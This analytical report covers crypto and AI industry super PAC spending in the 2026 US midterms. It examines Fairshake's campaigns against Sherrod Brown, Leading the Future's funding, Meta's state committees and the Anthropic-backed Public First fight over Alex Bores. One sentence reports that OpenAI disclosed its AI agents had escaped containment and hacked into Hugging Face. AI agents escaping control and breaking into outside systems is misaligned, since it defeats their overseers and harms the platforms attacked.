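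In October, Fairshake announced support for 32 House candidates, 19 Republicans and 13 Democrats (Mueller and Wu, 2026, *Crypto PACs’ House targets raise eyebrows*). For the Senate, it backed only Republicans.

The bill had still not passed in mid-November. Lummis argued for it again after the election (EconoTimes, *Lummis Says CLARITY Act Would Address Crypto Market Abuse After Senate Setback*, 2026), and she thinks it closes a token loophole that Democrats had raised (Daodu, *Will the CLARITY Act Pass Before the New Congress Takes Over*, 2026). If it doesn't pass before the new Congress begins in January, it will lapse, and supporters will have to start again with a less friendly Senate. Democrats needed a net gain of four seats for a majority, and in November they took seats from Republicans in at least six states, including Ohio.

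### Two campaigns against Sherrod Brown

Crypto super PACs spent more on Ohio's Senate race than on any other race in both 2024 and 2026. Both times they tried to defeat Sherrod Brown, a Democrat who served three terms in the Senate. He was one of the industry's best-known critics and had chaired the Senate Banking Committee, which helps write crypto law.

In 2024, crypto super PACs spent $40.1 million on Sherrod Brown's race against the Republican Bernie Moreno, about 30 percent of their spending that year. Brown lost, and Fairshake said he was leaving the Senate "thanks to our efforts." Coinbase's chief executive, Brian Armstrong, said "being anti-crypto is a good way to end your career."

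Fairshake had little basis for such a confident claim. Trump carried Ohio by 11.2 points in 2024 while Brown lost by less than four, so Brown did much better than his party's presidential candidate despite the advertising against him. The money may have decided a race that close, but a Democrat could easily have lost in Ohio that year without it.

In 2026 Brown sought Ohio's other Senate seat, which JD Vance had given up to become vice president. The governor had appointed Jon Husted, a Republican, to fill it until a special election. Early in his campaign Brown softened his position on crypto, describing it as part of the economy and calling for protections for its users, but this did not win over the industry. Husted voted for the Clarity Act, and Brown might lead the Banking Committee again if Democrats took the Senate.

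Fairshake announced $30 million in advertising against Brown in late September, less than a week after the Senate blocked the bill. It added $15 million in mid-October and $9 million about a week later, bringing its total above $55 million, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Crypto Megadonors Up Spending to Beat Sherrod Brown* (2026).

*In Ohio, Crypto Revenge Spending Runs Into a Data Center Backlash* (Davis-Diver, 2026) describes the campaign as revenge on Senate Democrats for the vote. The timing fits, but Brown was out of office and could not vote on the bill, and Fairshake did not target several Democrats who had voted no. Brown was an old opponent in a close race, so Fairshake might well have spent heavily against him even if the bill had passed.

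Fairshake spent much of the money through Defend American Jobs, its affiliate for Republican races. In *Crypto PACs spend big on Ohio Senate race*, Tomlin (2026) found from FEC filings that Fairshake transferred more than $24 million to the affiliate in September, and that the affiliate spent about the same amount in Ohio that month. About $18.6 million of that spending supported Husted. Over the whole campaign, crypto super PACs spent more than $40 million to promote Husted and $24 million to oppose Brown, according to *Crypto PACs spent $170 million on the midterms* (Grigera Naón, 2026).

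Brown dropped the softer tone and made the spending a campaign issue. In an October 2026 fundraising letter titled *The crypto crowd thinks they can buy this Senate seat*, he accused crypto companies of profiting from risky bets on other people's financial security and asked supporters for $2.5 million. In speeches he linked crypto to the data centers that AI companies were building in Ohio, which he blamed for higher electricity bills. That argument might reach voters who had no opinion on crypto regulation.

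Brown beat Husted, leading 48.5 percent to 46.6 percent with 88 percent of the vote counted when CNN called the race (Stevenson 2026, *Sherrod Brown Beats Jon Husted, boosting Democrats’ Senate chances*).

Brown might have won by more without the money, and nobody can measure how much Fairshake's advertising moved the vote in either year. In both elections, though, the outcome followed the national mood. Trump was winning Ohio easily in 2024, and by 2026 his popularity had "plummeted," as the political scientist David Niven told Stevenson. The damage to Fairshake is clearer, because it had used Brown's 2024 defeat as a warning to other politicians and his return makes that warning less frightening.

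### What the Ohio campaign cost

White's two figures for these losses seem to contradict each other. Crypto spent $64 million in Ohio alone, but Fairshake's three defeats in competitive general elections (Ohio, Wisconsin's 1st District and Michigan's 4th District) cost a total of $58.6 million.

White doesn't explain the difference, but the $64 million almost certainly covers every crypto super PAC, while the $58.6 million covers only Fairshake and its affiliates. Politico's October report supports this reading, since it put Fairshake's own Ohio spending at just over $55 million. White's breakdown for all crypto super PACs also supports it, because the $69.5 million they spent on the losing side of seven competitive general elections is enough to include the full $64 million in Ohio.

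The same figures suggest that Fairshake's network spent roughly $56 million in Ohio and other crypto committees roughly $8 million. This estimate takes into account the $1.9 million that crypto groups spent on the Wisconsin race and, judging by the other losses, less than $1 million in Michigan's 4th District. Most of the $8 million probably came from the Digital Freedom Fund, which had already committed $3 million to Ohio by early October and spent $9 million on all races.

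White compares the $58.6 million spent on the three defeats with the $170 million that all crypto super PACs spent. Fairshake's own total of $154.5 million is a better comparison, and the $58.6 million is 38 percent of it.

Americans for Financial Reform reached a similar total for Ohio, counting more than $60 million from crypto-backed PACs, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Crypto PACs pour more than $60 million into Ohio Senate race* (2026), published the day before the election.

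### How much crypto spent on the midterms

Three estimates of the industry's total election spending are close to one another. The Reuters row uses Kopecki's figures.

| Estimate | Date | Fairshake and affiliates | Other crypto groups | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters | 20 October | $150.8 million | About $25 million | About $176 million |
| White | 3 November | $154.5 million | About $16 million | $170.5 million |
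| PaidForPolitics | 11 November | $154.7 million | $13.5 million | $168.1 million |

White published the Fairshake figure on 13 November, ten days after the overall total, so the split in that row is approximate.

The estimates agree closely on Fairshake but differ on the smaller groups. The Reuters total is the highest despite having the earliest date. Kopecki doesn't list the groups behind the $25 million, but the article mentions $4.9 million that the Solana Policy Institute, a crypto advocacy group, "has given" to the midterms, so the Reuters total may include gifts to committees as well as money spent directly on races. PaidForPolitics includes only five committees. It leaves out First Principles Digital and a committee that supported one Senate candidate in Massachusetts, which together spent about $1.5 million, most of the gap between its total and White's.

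White's $170.5 million is the best figure for money spent for or against candidates, because its scope is clear and White used the same measure for 2024. It covers 100 House and Senate seats. Reuters' count of "more than 100 midterm races" is consistent with this, because a primary and a general election for the same seat can count as two races.

The median amount per seat fell from $817,000 in 2024 to $367,000 in 2026, and 26 seats received about $150,000 each. Ohio accounted for 38 percent of the total. Many of the smaller sums went to candidates who were almost certain to win, which rewards supporters and improves Fairshake's win rate.

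Crypto super PACs also favored Republicans in 2026, spending $125.5 million to help them and $45 million to help Democrats. Most of the money for Democrats went to primaries, where it helped one Democrat against another. No Democrat received more than about $1 million in a general election, compared with the $10 million each that Slotkin and Gallego received in 2024. Lang wrote in October that over two election cycles the industry had backed Democrats and Republicans "in roughly equal measure." That may be fair about the number of candidates, but it is wrong about the money spent in 2026.

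Grigera Naón put the combined funds of crypto super PACs at roughly $260 million, which would leave about $90 million after the election, before running costs. They can spend what remains in 2028, just as Fairshake used the $64 million it carried over from 2024 in these midterms.

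## Leading the Future and Meta: AI industry money for lighter regulation

The crypto industry's method spread to AI partly through the same people. Josh Vlasto, a spokesman and strategist for Fairshake, also co-leads Leading the Future, the largest AI super PAC. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz is a major donor to both. Leading the Future wants Congress to pass one light national standard for AI that overrides (in legal terms, "preempts") state AI laws. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram and develops AI models, has put its money into electing friendlier state officials.

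### The dispute over preemption

Congress has not passed a general law on AI, so states have started writing their own. New York's RAISE Act, for example, requires the largest AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Some states have also considered temporarily banning new data centers, the large computing sites that AI depends on.

Supporters of preemption argue that AI needs national rules because companies offer the same model in every state. If state rules conflicted, a developer would have to build different versions or follow the strictest rule everywhere, which would in effect let one state legislature make policy for the whole country. Keeping up with fifty sets of rules would also be harder for a start-up than for Google. Vlasto called for a "broad, national, consistent framework" in CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections*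 (2026), and said Congress should act soon because people are adopting AI so quickly. Steve Scalise, the Republican House majority leader, told CNBC that state laws were "hurting innovation" and that overriding them would be the foundation of whatever his party did on AI.

Opponents worry that Congress will cancel the state laws without replacing them. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat who co-chairs a House Democratic commission on AI, said members of both parties disapproved of "preempting with nothing." If Congress did replace them, the federal law could set either a floor, which states may exceed, or a ceiling, which they may not. Lieu noted that many Democrats had recently backed a children's online safety bill with a federal floor for privacy. A floor would not give Leading the Future the uniform rules it wants, because California or New York could still go further.

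The two sides' positions are closer than their campaigns against each other suggest. Brad Carson leads Public First Action, an Anthropic-funded nonprofit and Leading the Future's main rival. He accepts that preemption would be natural if Congress passed a comprehensive law. Vlasto denies that Leading the Future opposes all state laws and points to its support for the RAISE Act. But the group supported that law only after New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, persuaded legislators to weaken its reporting requirements and reduce its penalties, which brought it closer to a similar law in California. Leading the Future then spent about $8 million to defeat Alex Bores, a state legislator who had pushed for the stronger version, in a congressional primary. The group seems to want light, uniform rules rather than no rules at all.

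Republicans in Congress have tried several times to override state AI laws and have failed each time. By early December 2026, members had proposed three major bills on the most advanced AI, and none would override stronger state laws, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). The November elections also made an override less likely in the near future, because Democrats won control of Congress (Chow, *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, 2026) and Republicans will no longer decide which bills reach the House floor.

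### How Leading the Future works

Leading the Future launched in August 2025 and planned to begin in New York, California, Illinois and Ohio, according to Fortune (2025). Its leaders come from opposite parties. Vlasto worked for New York Democrats Senator Chuck Schumer and former governor Andrew Cuomo. Zac Moffatt was digital director of Mitt Romney's presidential campaign and runs Targeted Victory, a consulting firm whose clients include the Republican National Committee. Fortune reported that the group would also try to counter the case for regulation made by the prominent AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who have warned about the risks of more powerful systems.

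Like Fairshake, the group has an affiliate PAC for each party. American Mission works in Republican races and Think Big in Democratic ones. A linked nonprofit, Build American AI, has bought social media advertisements to urge Congress to set a single national standard.

By October 2026 Leading the Future was trying to influence at least 48 House and Senate races, according to *OpenAI總裁捐2500萬美元挺反監管陣營 安全承諾遭質疑*, the Taiwanese news site 鉅亨網's summary of a Reuters article. One of the group's candidates was Andy Barr, a Republican running for the Senate in Kentucky, who had said in March that he wanted a federal law to stop states from making or enforcing their own AI rules. Two of the group's other candidates, Julia Letlow for the Senate in Louisiana and Amanda McKinney for the House in Washington state, said more vaguely on their websites that they opposed overly strict regulation of AI.

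Of the 28 candidates the group had backed by the end of June, 25 had won their primaries, two had not yet faced voters and one, Jesse Jackson Jr., had lost, according to CNBC. Bores, whom the group opposed, also lost. This record can't show how many of the 25 would have won anyway, and it counts a small advertising purchase the same as the $8 million campaign against Bores.

### $50 million from one venture firm

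Andreessen Horowitz gave Leading the Future $50 million, about four fifths of the $62 million that Public Citizen counted from all AI and Big Tech companies through June. The firm invests in many AI companies, including OpenAI, and profits if they grow. It also gave $1.65 million to the Congressional Leadership Fund, a super PAC for House Republicans. By Claypool's figures, the other AI and Big Tech companies together gave federal super PACs about $8 million through March, and $6 million of that went to MAGA Inc.

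Most of the AI money in Public Citizen's count therefore came from one investor, Andreessen Horowitz. Apart from that firm, the only AI company among the ten largest crypto, AI and betting donors is Tools for Humanity, which scans people's eyes to prove that they are human. The large AI developers either stayed out of federal super PACs or gave in ways the count misses, such as through nonprofits, state committees and their executives' personal donations.

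Accounts differ on whether the firm or its founders gave the $50 million. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) cites filings in which Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, while Claypool lists the same sum as a gift from the firm. Claypool is probably right, because Reuters found that each founder had given only about $4 million of his own money by August, mostly to MAGA Inc. The founders' names probably appear in the filings because FEC rules attribute a partnership's gift to its partners as well. If the founders had given the money personally, Public Citizen would have excluded it, and its total for AI and Big Tech would have been about $12 million.

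Claypool's June report lists $51.65 million from the firm, while Reuters found $81 million. The firm's gift of about $24 million to Fairshake, which the report probably left out, explains most of the gap. Adding it brings Claypool's total to about $75.5 million, and gifts between April and August could easily account for the remaining $6 million or so.

The partnership rule may also explain why an otherwise careful count omits this large gift, though this is a guess. Claypool removed duplicate entries, and the gift would have looked like a duplicate if a filing listed it once under the firm's name and again under each partner's.

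The correction doesn't change the AI total, because Public Citizen would classify money for Fairshake as crypto money. The firm's $81 million is roughly an eighth of what Public Citizen counted from all US companies through June.

Claypool also cites a *New York Times* total of $115.5 million for the firm and its founders. Reuters' figures for the same three donors add up to about $89 million. The *Times* may have covered a longer period or included gifts that do not appear in federal filings.

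### Greg Brockman, his wife and OpenAI

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and co-founder, and his wife Anna gave Leading the Future $25 million in 2025. Their gift and the $50 million from Andreessen Horowitz made up almost all of the $75.1 million the group had reported receiving by the end of March 2026. The group has named other backers, including investors Joe Lonsdale and Ron Conway and the AI company Perplexity, but they can't have given its federal committee much by then.

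Public Citizen's count excludes the Brockmans' donations because they gave their own money. Many people nonetheless treated Leading the Future as OpenAI's super PAC. OpenAI objected in *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026), a statement published on 1 June. "No outside political group speaks for OpenAI or represents our company’s views," it wrote. The company said it had never given to a super PAC, a candidate or a campaign and had no employee-funded PAC. It described the Brockmans' support for Leading the Future as personal, and said it did not direct the group or have any view into its operations.

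The company's critics point to how the group started. Claypool cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that Brockman and Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, were involved in starting it. OpenAI's statement doesn't mention Lehane or discuss the founding. Both accounts could be true, since a company may not control a group its executives helped set up. But Lehane runs OpenAI's political work, so his involvement would be harder to treat as private than a wealthy couple's donation.

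OpenAI and Leading the Future also came to hold different positions on regulation. Rozen (2026) reported in *OpenAI president urges AI safeguards as group he funds opposes regulation* that the group opposes rules that "unduly constrain or delay" the development of AI. By October, OpenAI was calling for binding national safety rules. It was also backing two bipartisan bills that would force AI companies to accept independent audits, according to Yildirim (2026) in *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC*. Brockman had signed President Trump's voluntary safety agreement, which commits companies to work with independent auditors.

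Charlie Blaettler of the Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that supports stronger AI rules, accused some industry leaders of publicly endorsing safety rules because voters like them while funding candidates who oppose them. Brockman has a partial defense, because he gave the money in 2025, well before safety became a much more urgent subject for OpenAI. That change came in July 2026, when the company disclosed that its AI agents had escaped containment and hacked into the AI platform Hugging Face. Brockman had also written in 2025 that supporting AI did not mean opposing regulation.

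By the summer of 2026, some OpenAI employees criticized the gift as an attempt by the company's leadership to block regulation, and a group of them said in July that they would pool more than $200,000 for the Guardrails Alliance, according to *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026). Brockman had said in a May interview that he didn't agree with all of Leading the Future's spending decisions. In June he told staff on Slack that he felt terrible about the "distraction" the group had caused and had no plans to give more.

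### How much did Leading the Future raise?

Leading the Future said it had raised $125 million by the end of 2025, but its federal filings through March 2026 show $75.1 million, about $50 million less. In August 2026, a person familiar with its funding put the total at $140 million. Money raised after March could explain some of the difference between that total and the filings, but it can't explain why the filings show less than the group said it had raised by the end of 2025.

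Half of that $50 million was probably a second gift that the Brockmans promised but never made. Leading the Future had said the couple would give $50 million in two equal parts, and in February it told *The New York Times* that the second part would come by the end of March. The money had not arrived by the end of June, and the *Times* reported on 30 September that the couple had dropped the plan. The group seems to have counted promises as money raised. Some of the rest may have gone to the group's nonprofit, Build American AI.

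The group's spending provides another check on the $140 million. White counted $79 million in spending on federal races by all AI super PACs, and Public First's network had spent $20 million of that by the end of June. Leading the Future can therefore have spent no more than about $59 million on candidates for Congress. It finished the elections with just over $20 million in the bank, according to Stan. Together these come to roughly $80 million, so the group either spent about $60 million of the reported total on other things, such as staff, state races and the nonprofit, or never received it. The $140 million is best read as a claim about how much the group could draw on, which would help it intimidate politicians whether or not it ever had the cash.

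Some of the money Leading the Future did spend is also hard to trace. *The Intercept*, an investigative news site, found that the super PAC had routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). A watchdog group alleges that the practice breaks FEC disclosure rules.

### The South Carolina Senate race

Leading the Future spent more to support Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina, than any other candidate in a competitive general election. Trump had picked her to take the seat of her late brother, Lindsey Graham, and held three rallies for her. Her Democratic opponent, the pediatrician Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline".

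Two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting Graham, according to Stan. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, counted nearly $4.1 million in AI money, including spending on Graham's primary runoff. White published her figure the morning after the election, a day before Stan's appeared, so Stan's higher number may include late filings. By either count, the group spent more on this race than on any other general-election race.

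Andrews won in South Carolina, which had not elected a Democrat to the Senate since 1998. She led by about 51 percent to 47 percent with roughly 86 percent of the expected vote counted, according to Raw Story's *Stunning upset in deep red South Carolina* (2026).

The national swing toward Democrats doesn't fully explain the result. *In Democrats' second Senate flip of the night* (Gioino, 2026) reported that Graham ran about 10 points behind her party's candidate for governor, so many voters must have supported a Republican for governor and rejected Graham. They may have disliked data centers, or they may have resented Trump's choice of a famous senator's sister. Gioino stresses Trump's role, while Stan and Chow stress anger about AI. The vote totals can't settle the question. The money failed to protect Graham, and it may have made the nickname more believable, since an AI industry group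 was paying for her advertisements.

### Fewer bets on contested races

South Carolina was an exception to Leading the Future's approach in the fall. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found from FEC records that the group and its rival, Public First, had spent $50.7 million on primaries, mostly in competitive races. By late October, only 5 percent of direct spending by AI super PACs had gone to contested general elections. Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on general elections by 26 October, when its network still had tens of millions of dollars available. Its final total was about $10 million, mostly for candidates in safe seats.

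In North Carolina's 1st District, Leading the Future spent $509,000 to help the Republican Laurie Buckhout win her primary. In the general election, the Guardrails Alliance spent $612,000 against her, and White lists no Leading the Future money in her defense. Buckhout lost to the Democratic incumbent, Don Davis.

The analysts Sledge interviewed think the group pulled back because it realized how unpopular AI had become. Claypool told him the companies had "underestimated how much the public despises the data center buildout". Campaign Legal Center cites a Gallup poll in which 70 percent of Americans opposed AI data centers in their area, and on election day voters rejected data centers in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures. In September, about 100 Democratic campaign workers signed an open letter urging party leaders to refuse Leading the Future's money. An advertisement from an unpopular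 donor can lose a candidate votes, so the group might have helped some of its allies most by staying out of their races.

Leading the Future probably had reasons besides the backlash to stay out of close races. Most congressional districts are safe for one party, so a group that wants to influence who sits in Congress gets more for its money in primaries. Leading the Future had always planned to support both parties, and attacking Democrats in close races would have made enemies in a party that looked likely to win. Saving money for the next cycle can also be useful, as Fairshake had shown after 2024. But if Leading the Future had intended from the start to stay out of close races, the nearly $5 million it spent in South Carolina is hard to explain.

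Some people on its own side also thought the approach had failed. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. By then OpenAI was already one of several backers of the American Infrastructure Alliance, according to a 1 October report by Yildirim. The new group is due to start in 2027 and plans to work with local politicians on standards for data centers and head off bans on building them.

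### Meta's four committees for state races

Meta focused on state politics much earlier. In 2025 it set up two super PACs to oppose what it saw as a flood of burdensome state AI bills, according to AllSides' *Meta drops $65 million into super PACs to boost tech-friendly state candidates* (2026). By February 2026 it had committed $65 million to four committees, its largest election investment so far.

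| Committee | Where it works | Whom it supports |
|---|---|---|
| American Technology Excellence Project | Several states | Both parties |
| Mobilizing Economic Transformation Across California | California | Candidates friendly to tech |
| Forge the Future Project | Texas | Republicans |
| Making Our Tomorrow | Illinois | Democrats |

Meta gave $45 million to the American Technology Excellence Project and $20 million to the California committee. These two gifts account for all $65 million, so the Texas and Illinois committees probably received their money through the national committee, as Fairshake's affiliates do.

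Brian Baker, a Republican strategist, runs the national committee with help from Hilltop Public Solutions, a Democratic consulting firm. Baker said the country needed state legislators who would "champion our tech future, not cede it to global adversaries", according to Quartz (2025). Like the case for preemption, his argument treats state AI laws as a threat to national competitiveness. The two strategies also complement each other, because legislators in California, Texas and Illinois will decide what rules Meta has to follow as long as Congress doesn't override state laws.

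Reuters describes all four committees as backing candidates in state races. Claypool also treats the $65 million as money for non-federal committees, which is why Public Citizen's count of FEC filings doesn't include it. Common Dreams reported that the Texas and Illinois committees would work on congressional races, but that appears to be a mistake.

Meta later took back $25 million, more than a third of the money, which reduced its net contribution to $40 million. The national committee refunded $22 million in July and August, and the California committee refunded $3 million in August, according to Anastasakos (2026), in *Zuckerberg’s $65M Political Power Play Takes A Turn*, which draws on a *New York Times* report. Meta called the refunds "adjustments" and wouldn't explain them. Meta's net state contribution was about a third smaller than the $62 million that AI and Big Tech companies gave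 federally through June, though comparisons that use the original $65 million make it look larger.

The refunds came the same summer that Brockman decided to stop giving and Leading the Future reduced its spending. Meta may have had the same worry about public opinion, or its committees may have found fewer useful races than they expected.

The California committee spent about $1.2 million supporting Xavier Becerra, the Democratic nominee for governor. Meta's committees also backed candidates of both parties in primaries, especially in states that were considering AI laws or bans on new data centers.

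At least nine Democrats backed by tech donors won seats in California's legislature, according to Wolffe (2026), in *Voters rebuked Elon Musk, but not California billionaires’ spending in down-ballot races*. Most of the wins came in safe Democratic districts (KQED, *Across California, Big Tech Spending Led to Election Wins*, 2026). These districts can still have competitive races in November because California's top two primary candidates advance to the general election regardless of party. If both are Democrats, donors can help a moderate beat a progressive who wants stricter rules for the industry.

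The strategy didn't always work. In a district north of San Francisco, a super PAC funded by two Silicon Valley billionaires spent nearly $4 million supporting a county supervisor against Jackie Elward, a progressive city council member with union backing. Elward made the spending a campaign issue and won. Meta did not fund that super PAC, and neither Wolffe nor KQED separates the candidates Meta backed from those backed by other tech donors, so the California results are only a rough guide to how effective Meta's spending was.

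## Anthropic, Public First and the New York 12th District primary

Leading the Future's main opponent, the nonprofit Public First Action, also received AI money. Anthropic gave it $40 million, and Anthropic employees gave about $3 million to a super PAC in the same network. The two opposing networks spent more than $23 million on one Democratic primary in Manhattan, largely to influence politicians elsewhere.

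### How AI money came to oppose AI money

Dario and Daniela Amodei left OpenAI in early 2021 over disagreements about AI safety and co-founded Anthropic. Regulation became an election issue for AI companies after 2024, when California state senator Scott Wiener wrote a bill to regulate the most advanced models. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Anthropic cautiously supported an amended version, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. The company later endorsed other California AI bills.

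Adam Kovacevich, a former Google executive who runs the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, told Rogelberg that Leading the Future was a direct response to Anthropic's work on these laws. Anthropic (2026) presented its own spending as a response to its opponents, writing when it announced its first gift in February 2026 that "vast resources" had gone to groups that opposed AI safeguards and that it did not want to "sit on the sidelines." Both accounts fit the dates, since Anthropic supported state bills before Leading the Future existed but announced its first large political gift six months after its opponents had organized.

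### Public First Action and its PACs

Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman from Oklahoma, and Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman from Utah, co-founded Public First Action to counter Leading the Future. Public First Action is a 501(c)(4) nonprofit with three linked PACs, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Jobs and Democracy PAC supports Democrats, Defending Our Values PAC supports Republicans, and a super PAC called Public First works with both parties. The Public First super PAC has bought no advertisements about candidates itself and passes its money on, mostly to Jobs and Democracy PAC. This may be why the group's spokesman told Reuters that its election money went through two PACs.

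Anthropic listed four policies that it and the nonprofit both support:

- Developers of the most powerful models should tell the public more about how they manage risks.
- Congress should pass strong federal rules and leave state laws alone unless it does.
- The United States should limit exports of AI chips to its rivals.
- Regulation should concentrate on the most serious near-term dangers, such as AI-enabled biological weapons and cyberattacks.

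In July, Anthropic (2026) went further and called for independent testing of dangerous models, civil penalties, and a way for governments to slow or block the release of models that pose a serious risk of catastrophe.

Leading the Future had threatened politicians who pushed for strict AI laws. Public First offered to protect them, and Carson promised that "no elected official will stand alone when they back AI safeguards." Citation Needed's *Public First* lists the network's first $23.3 million in spending, of which 56 percent went to support Democrat Alex Bores in New York and about a third went to Republican races in states such as Texas, Utah and Alabama.

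Carson told Newsday that the group had raised $30 million from nongovernmental organizations before Anthropic gave anything. The group had raised more than $80 million by 30 June, a quarter of it in the previous ten days. By August the total had reached $100 million, and Anthropic's second gift, made after 30 June, was large enough to account for the whole increase. The company had by then given about 40 percent of the money.

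### What Anthropic and its employees gave

Public Citizen's count includes none of the money in this table.

| Donor | Recipient | Amount | Date in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Public First Action | $20 million | 12 February (announced) |
| Anthropic | Public First Action | $20 million | 21 July (announced) |
| Dario Amodei, chief executive | Public First super PAC | $1 million | 4 May |
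| Five other Anthropic employees | Public First super PAC | $2.15 million | 8 to 22 June |
| Anthropic employees | AnthroPAC | Up to $5,000 each per year | From April |

Public First's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026), its FEC filing for April to June, shows that four Anthropic employees and a Google DeepMind engineer gave the super PAC $2.4 million between 8 and 11 June. On 12 June, eleven days before the New York primary, the super PAC sent $2 million to Jobs and Democracy PAC, which was then advertising heavily for Bores. The personal gifts very likely helped pay for outside support for his campaign.

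Reuters reported that the super PAC took in $3.9 million, while Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026) reported $4.9 million. The extra $1 million came from Public First Action, and Reuters seems to have left it out to avoid double-counting the network's money.

Anthropic registered AnthroPAC, a traditional employee-funded PAC, on 3 April, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026). The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic files to create PAC aiming to back candidates from both parties* reported that the PAC would have a bipartisan board. AnthroPAC's contributions are small compared with the other sums in the table, but it is the only one of these channels that can put Anthropic's name on a check to a candidate.

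### Why the $40 million is missing from FEC data

Anthropic made two corporate gifts totaling $40 million to a nonprofit that doesn't have to name its donors, so the public knows about them only because Anthropic announced them.

When Public First Action, a nonprofit, gives money to a super PAC, the filing lists the nonprofit as the donor. Jobs and Democracy PAC had raised $20.7 million by the end of September, including $15.4 million from Public First Action, according to Transformer. Public Citizen correctly excludes these gifts because Public First Action isn't a for-profit company.

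Anthropic says none of its money reaches a super PAC. If that is true, even a complete record of election money would not include the $40 million, because it paid for something else. If the company had given its first $20 million to a super PAC, Public Citizen's figure for AI and Big Tech companies through June would have been $82 million instead of $62 million.

### Public education or election spending?

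Anthropic says that both gifts support education and policy work and "cannot be used to influence the election of any candidate." A spokesman for the group told CNBC the same about the first gift. The February announcement mentioned public education but did not mention a ban on using the money in elections. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) treated the gift as support for a group that was backing congressional candidates.

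The group's totals are consistent with the restriction. If half of the $100 million went to elections, all of Anthropic's $40 million could have been in the other half. By the end of June, other donors had given about $60 million, several times what the network needed for Bores. But the nonprofit doesn't publish accounts that match donors to spending, so outsiders can't check whether it followed the restriction.

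Even a restricted gift can help a group spend more on elections. If Anthropic pays for Public First Action's education work, the group can spend more of its other donors' money on candidates. Without Anthropic's gifts, it would have had to spend less on education or candidates, or raise more elsewhere. The gifts could therefore have strengthened the election campaign, as critics say, even if Anthropic is right about where its dollars went.

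Education can also resemble campaigning, because an advertisement that praises a politician's record can help in an election even if it never asks for a vote. In July, Public First Action announced a $15 million project to support Republican lawmakers who had backed AI safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI safety group launches $15 million campaign for Republicans*. The first $7 million of advertising featured three senators and Byron Donalds, a congressman running for governor of Florida. Leading the Future had also funded a PAC that supported Donalds. No public information shows whether Anthropic's money paid for the July advertisements.

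Josh Vlasto of Leading the Future accused Anthropic, its investors and "the dark-money groups it funds" of trying to buy Bores a seat. Carson replied that most of the early money had come from elsewhere, and called the contest "two philosophical movements fighting it out," each with wealthy supporters. He told CNBC that employees of OpenAI, Google and other AI companies had also contributed. This is a reasonable answer to the charge that Public First is merely Anthropic's tool, but not to the complaint about secrecy, and the group's spokesman still declined to name the other donors in August. Although Leading the Future's largest known donors appear in FEC filings, it also has a nonprofit that can keep donors secret.

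Campaign Legal Center objects to the spending on both sides. It counts Anthropic among a small group of AI donors whose money drowns out the public, whatever policies they support. On this view, even AI companies that campaign for stricter rules are trying to choose their own regulators.

Some critics also suspect that Anthropic wants rules that would help its business. The company answers that regulation would bring it more scrutiny, and that transparency rules should apply only to developers of the most powerful models, so they wouldn't burden small competitors. That is a fair defense of the transparency rules, but Anthropic also wants chip export controls and measures against "distillation" (training a model on the output of a rival's), and both would hold back Chinese competitors. These policies may be good for national security, but they would also protect Anthropic's market.

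### Bores and the race for the 12th District

The 12th District covers much of central Manhattan and is so Democratic that the primary usually decides who represents it. Jerry Nadler was retiring from the seat. Bores, a 35-year-old state assemblyman and former computer engineer, entered the race in October 2025, and the next month Leading the Future promised to stop him.

It objected to the RAISE Act, which Bores had sponsored. The law covers "catastrophic" risks, meaning events that could injure more than 50 people, such as the creation of a new virus. Micah Lasher, another assemblyman and Bores's main rival in the primary, had co-sponsored the act. Lasher also supported a moratorium on new data centers, but Bores did not.

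Most of Bores's early money came from outside the district. In February, City & State (2026) found that 16 percent of the $2.2 million his own campaign had raised came from Manhattan, compared with 68 percent for Lasher. By early June, Anthropic employees had made 56 contributions to his campaign totaling $186,000, and OpenAI employees had made 21 totaling $57,500, even though OpenAI's president was funding the campaign against him.

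Outside spending began slowly. Leading the Future had spent $1.1 million on attacks when Public First Action's Democratic arm put in its first $450,000, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026). In March, each side gave a reporter a poll to show that its advertisements were working. Only Public First's poll had Bores in the lead, as Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI’s high-stakes midterm race* reported.

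Most of the spending came in the last three weeks.

| Super PAC | Position on Bores | By 4 June | Whole race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs and Democracy PAC (Public First) | For | $3.0 million | $15.0 million |
| You Can Push Back (Chris Larsen) | For | $1.9 million | $3.3 million |
| Dream NYC and any others | For | $0.6 million | About $0.9 million |
| Think Big (Leading the Future) | Against | $4.2 million | $8.2 million |
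| Total | | $9.7 million | $27.4 million |

The June figures come from Transformer. The overall total comes from AInauten's *The $27 million AI proxy war over Alex Bores*, and the third row is that total minus the figures for the larger groups. Larsen, a crypto billionaire and Anthropic investor, said he got involved because of "OpenAI's threats to make examples of candidates" who wanted regulation. OpenAI denies directing Leading the Future.

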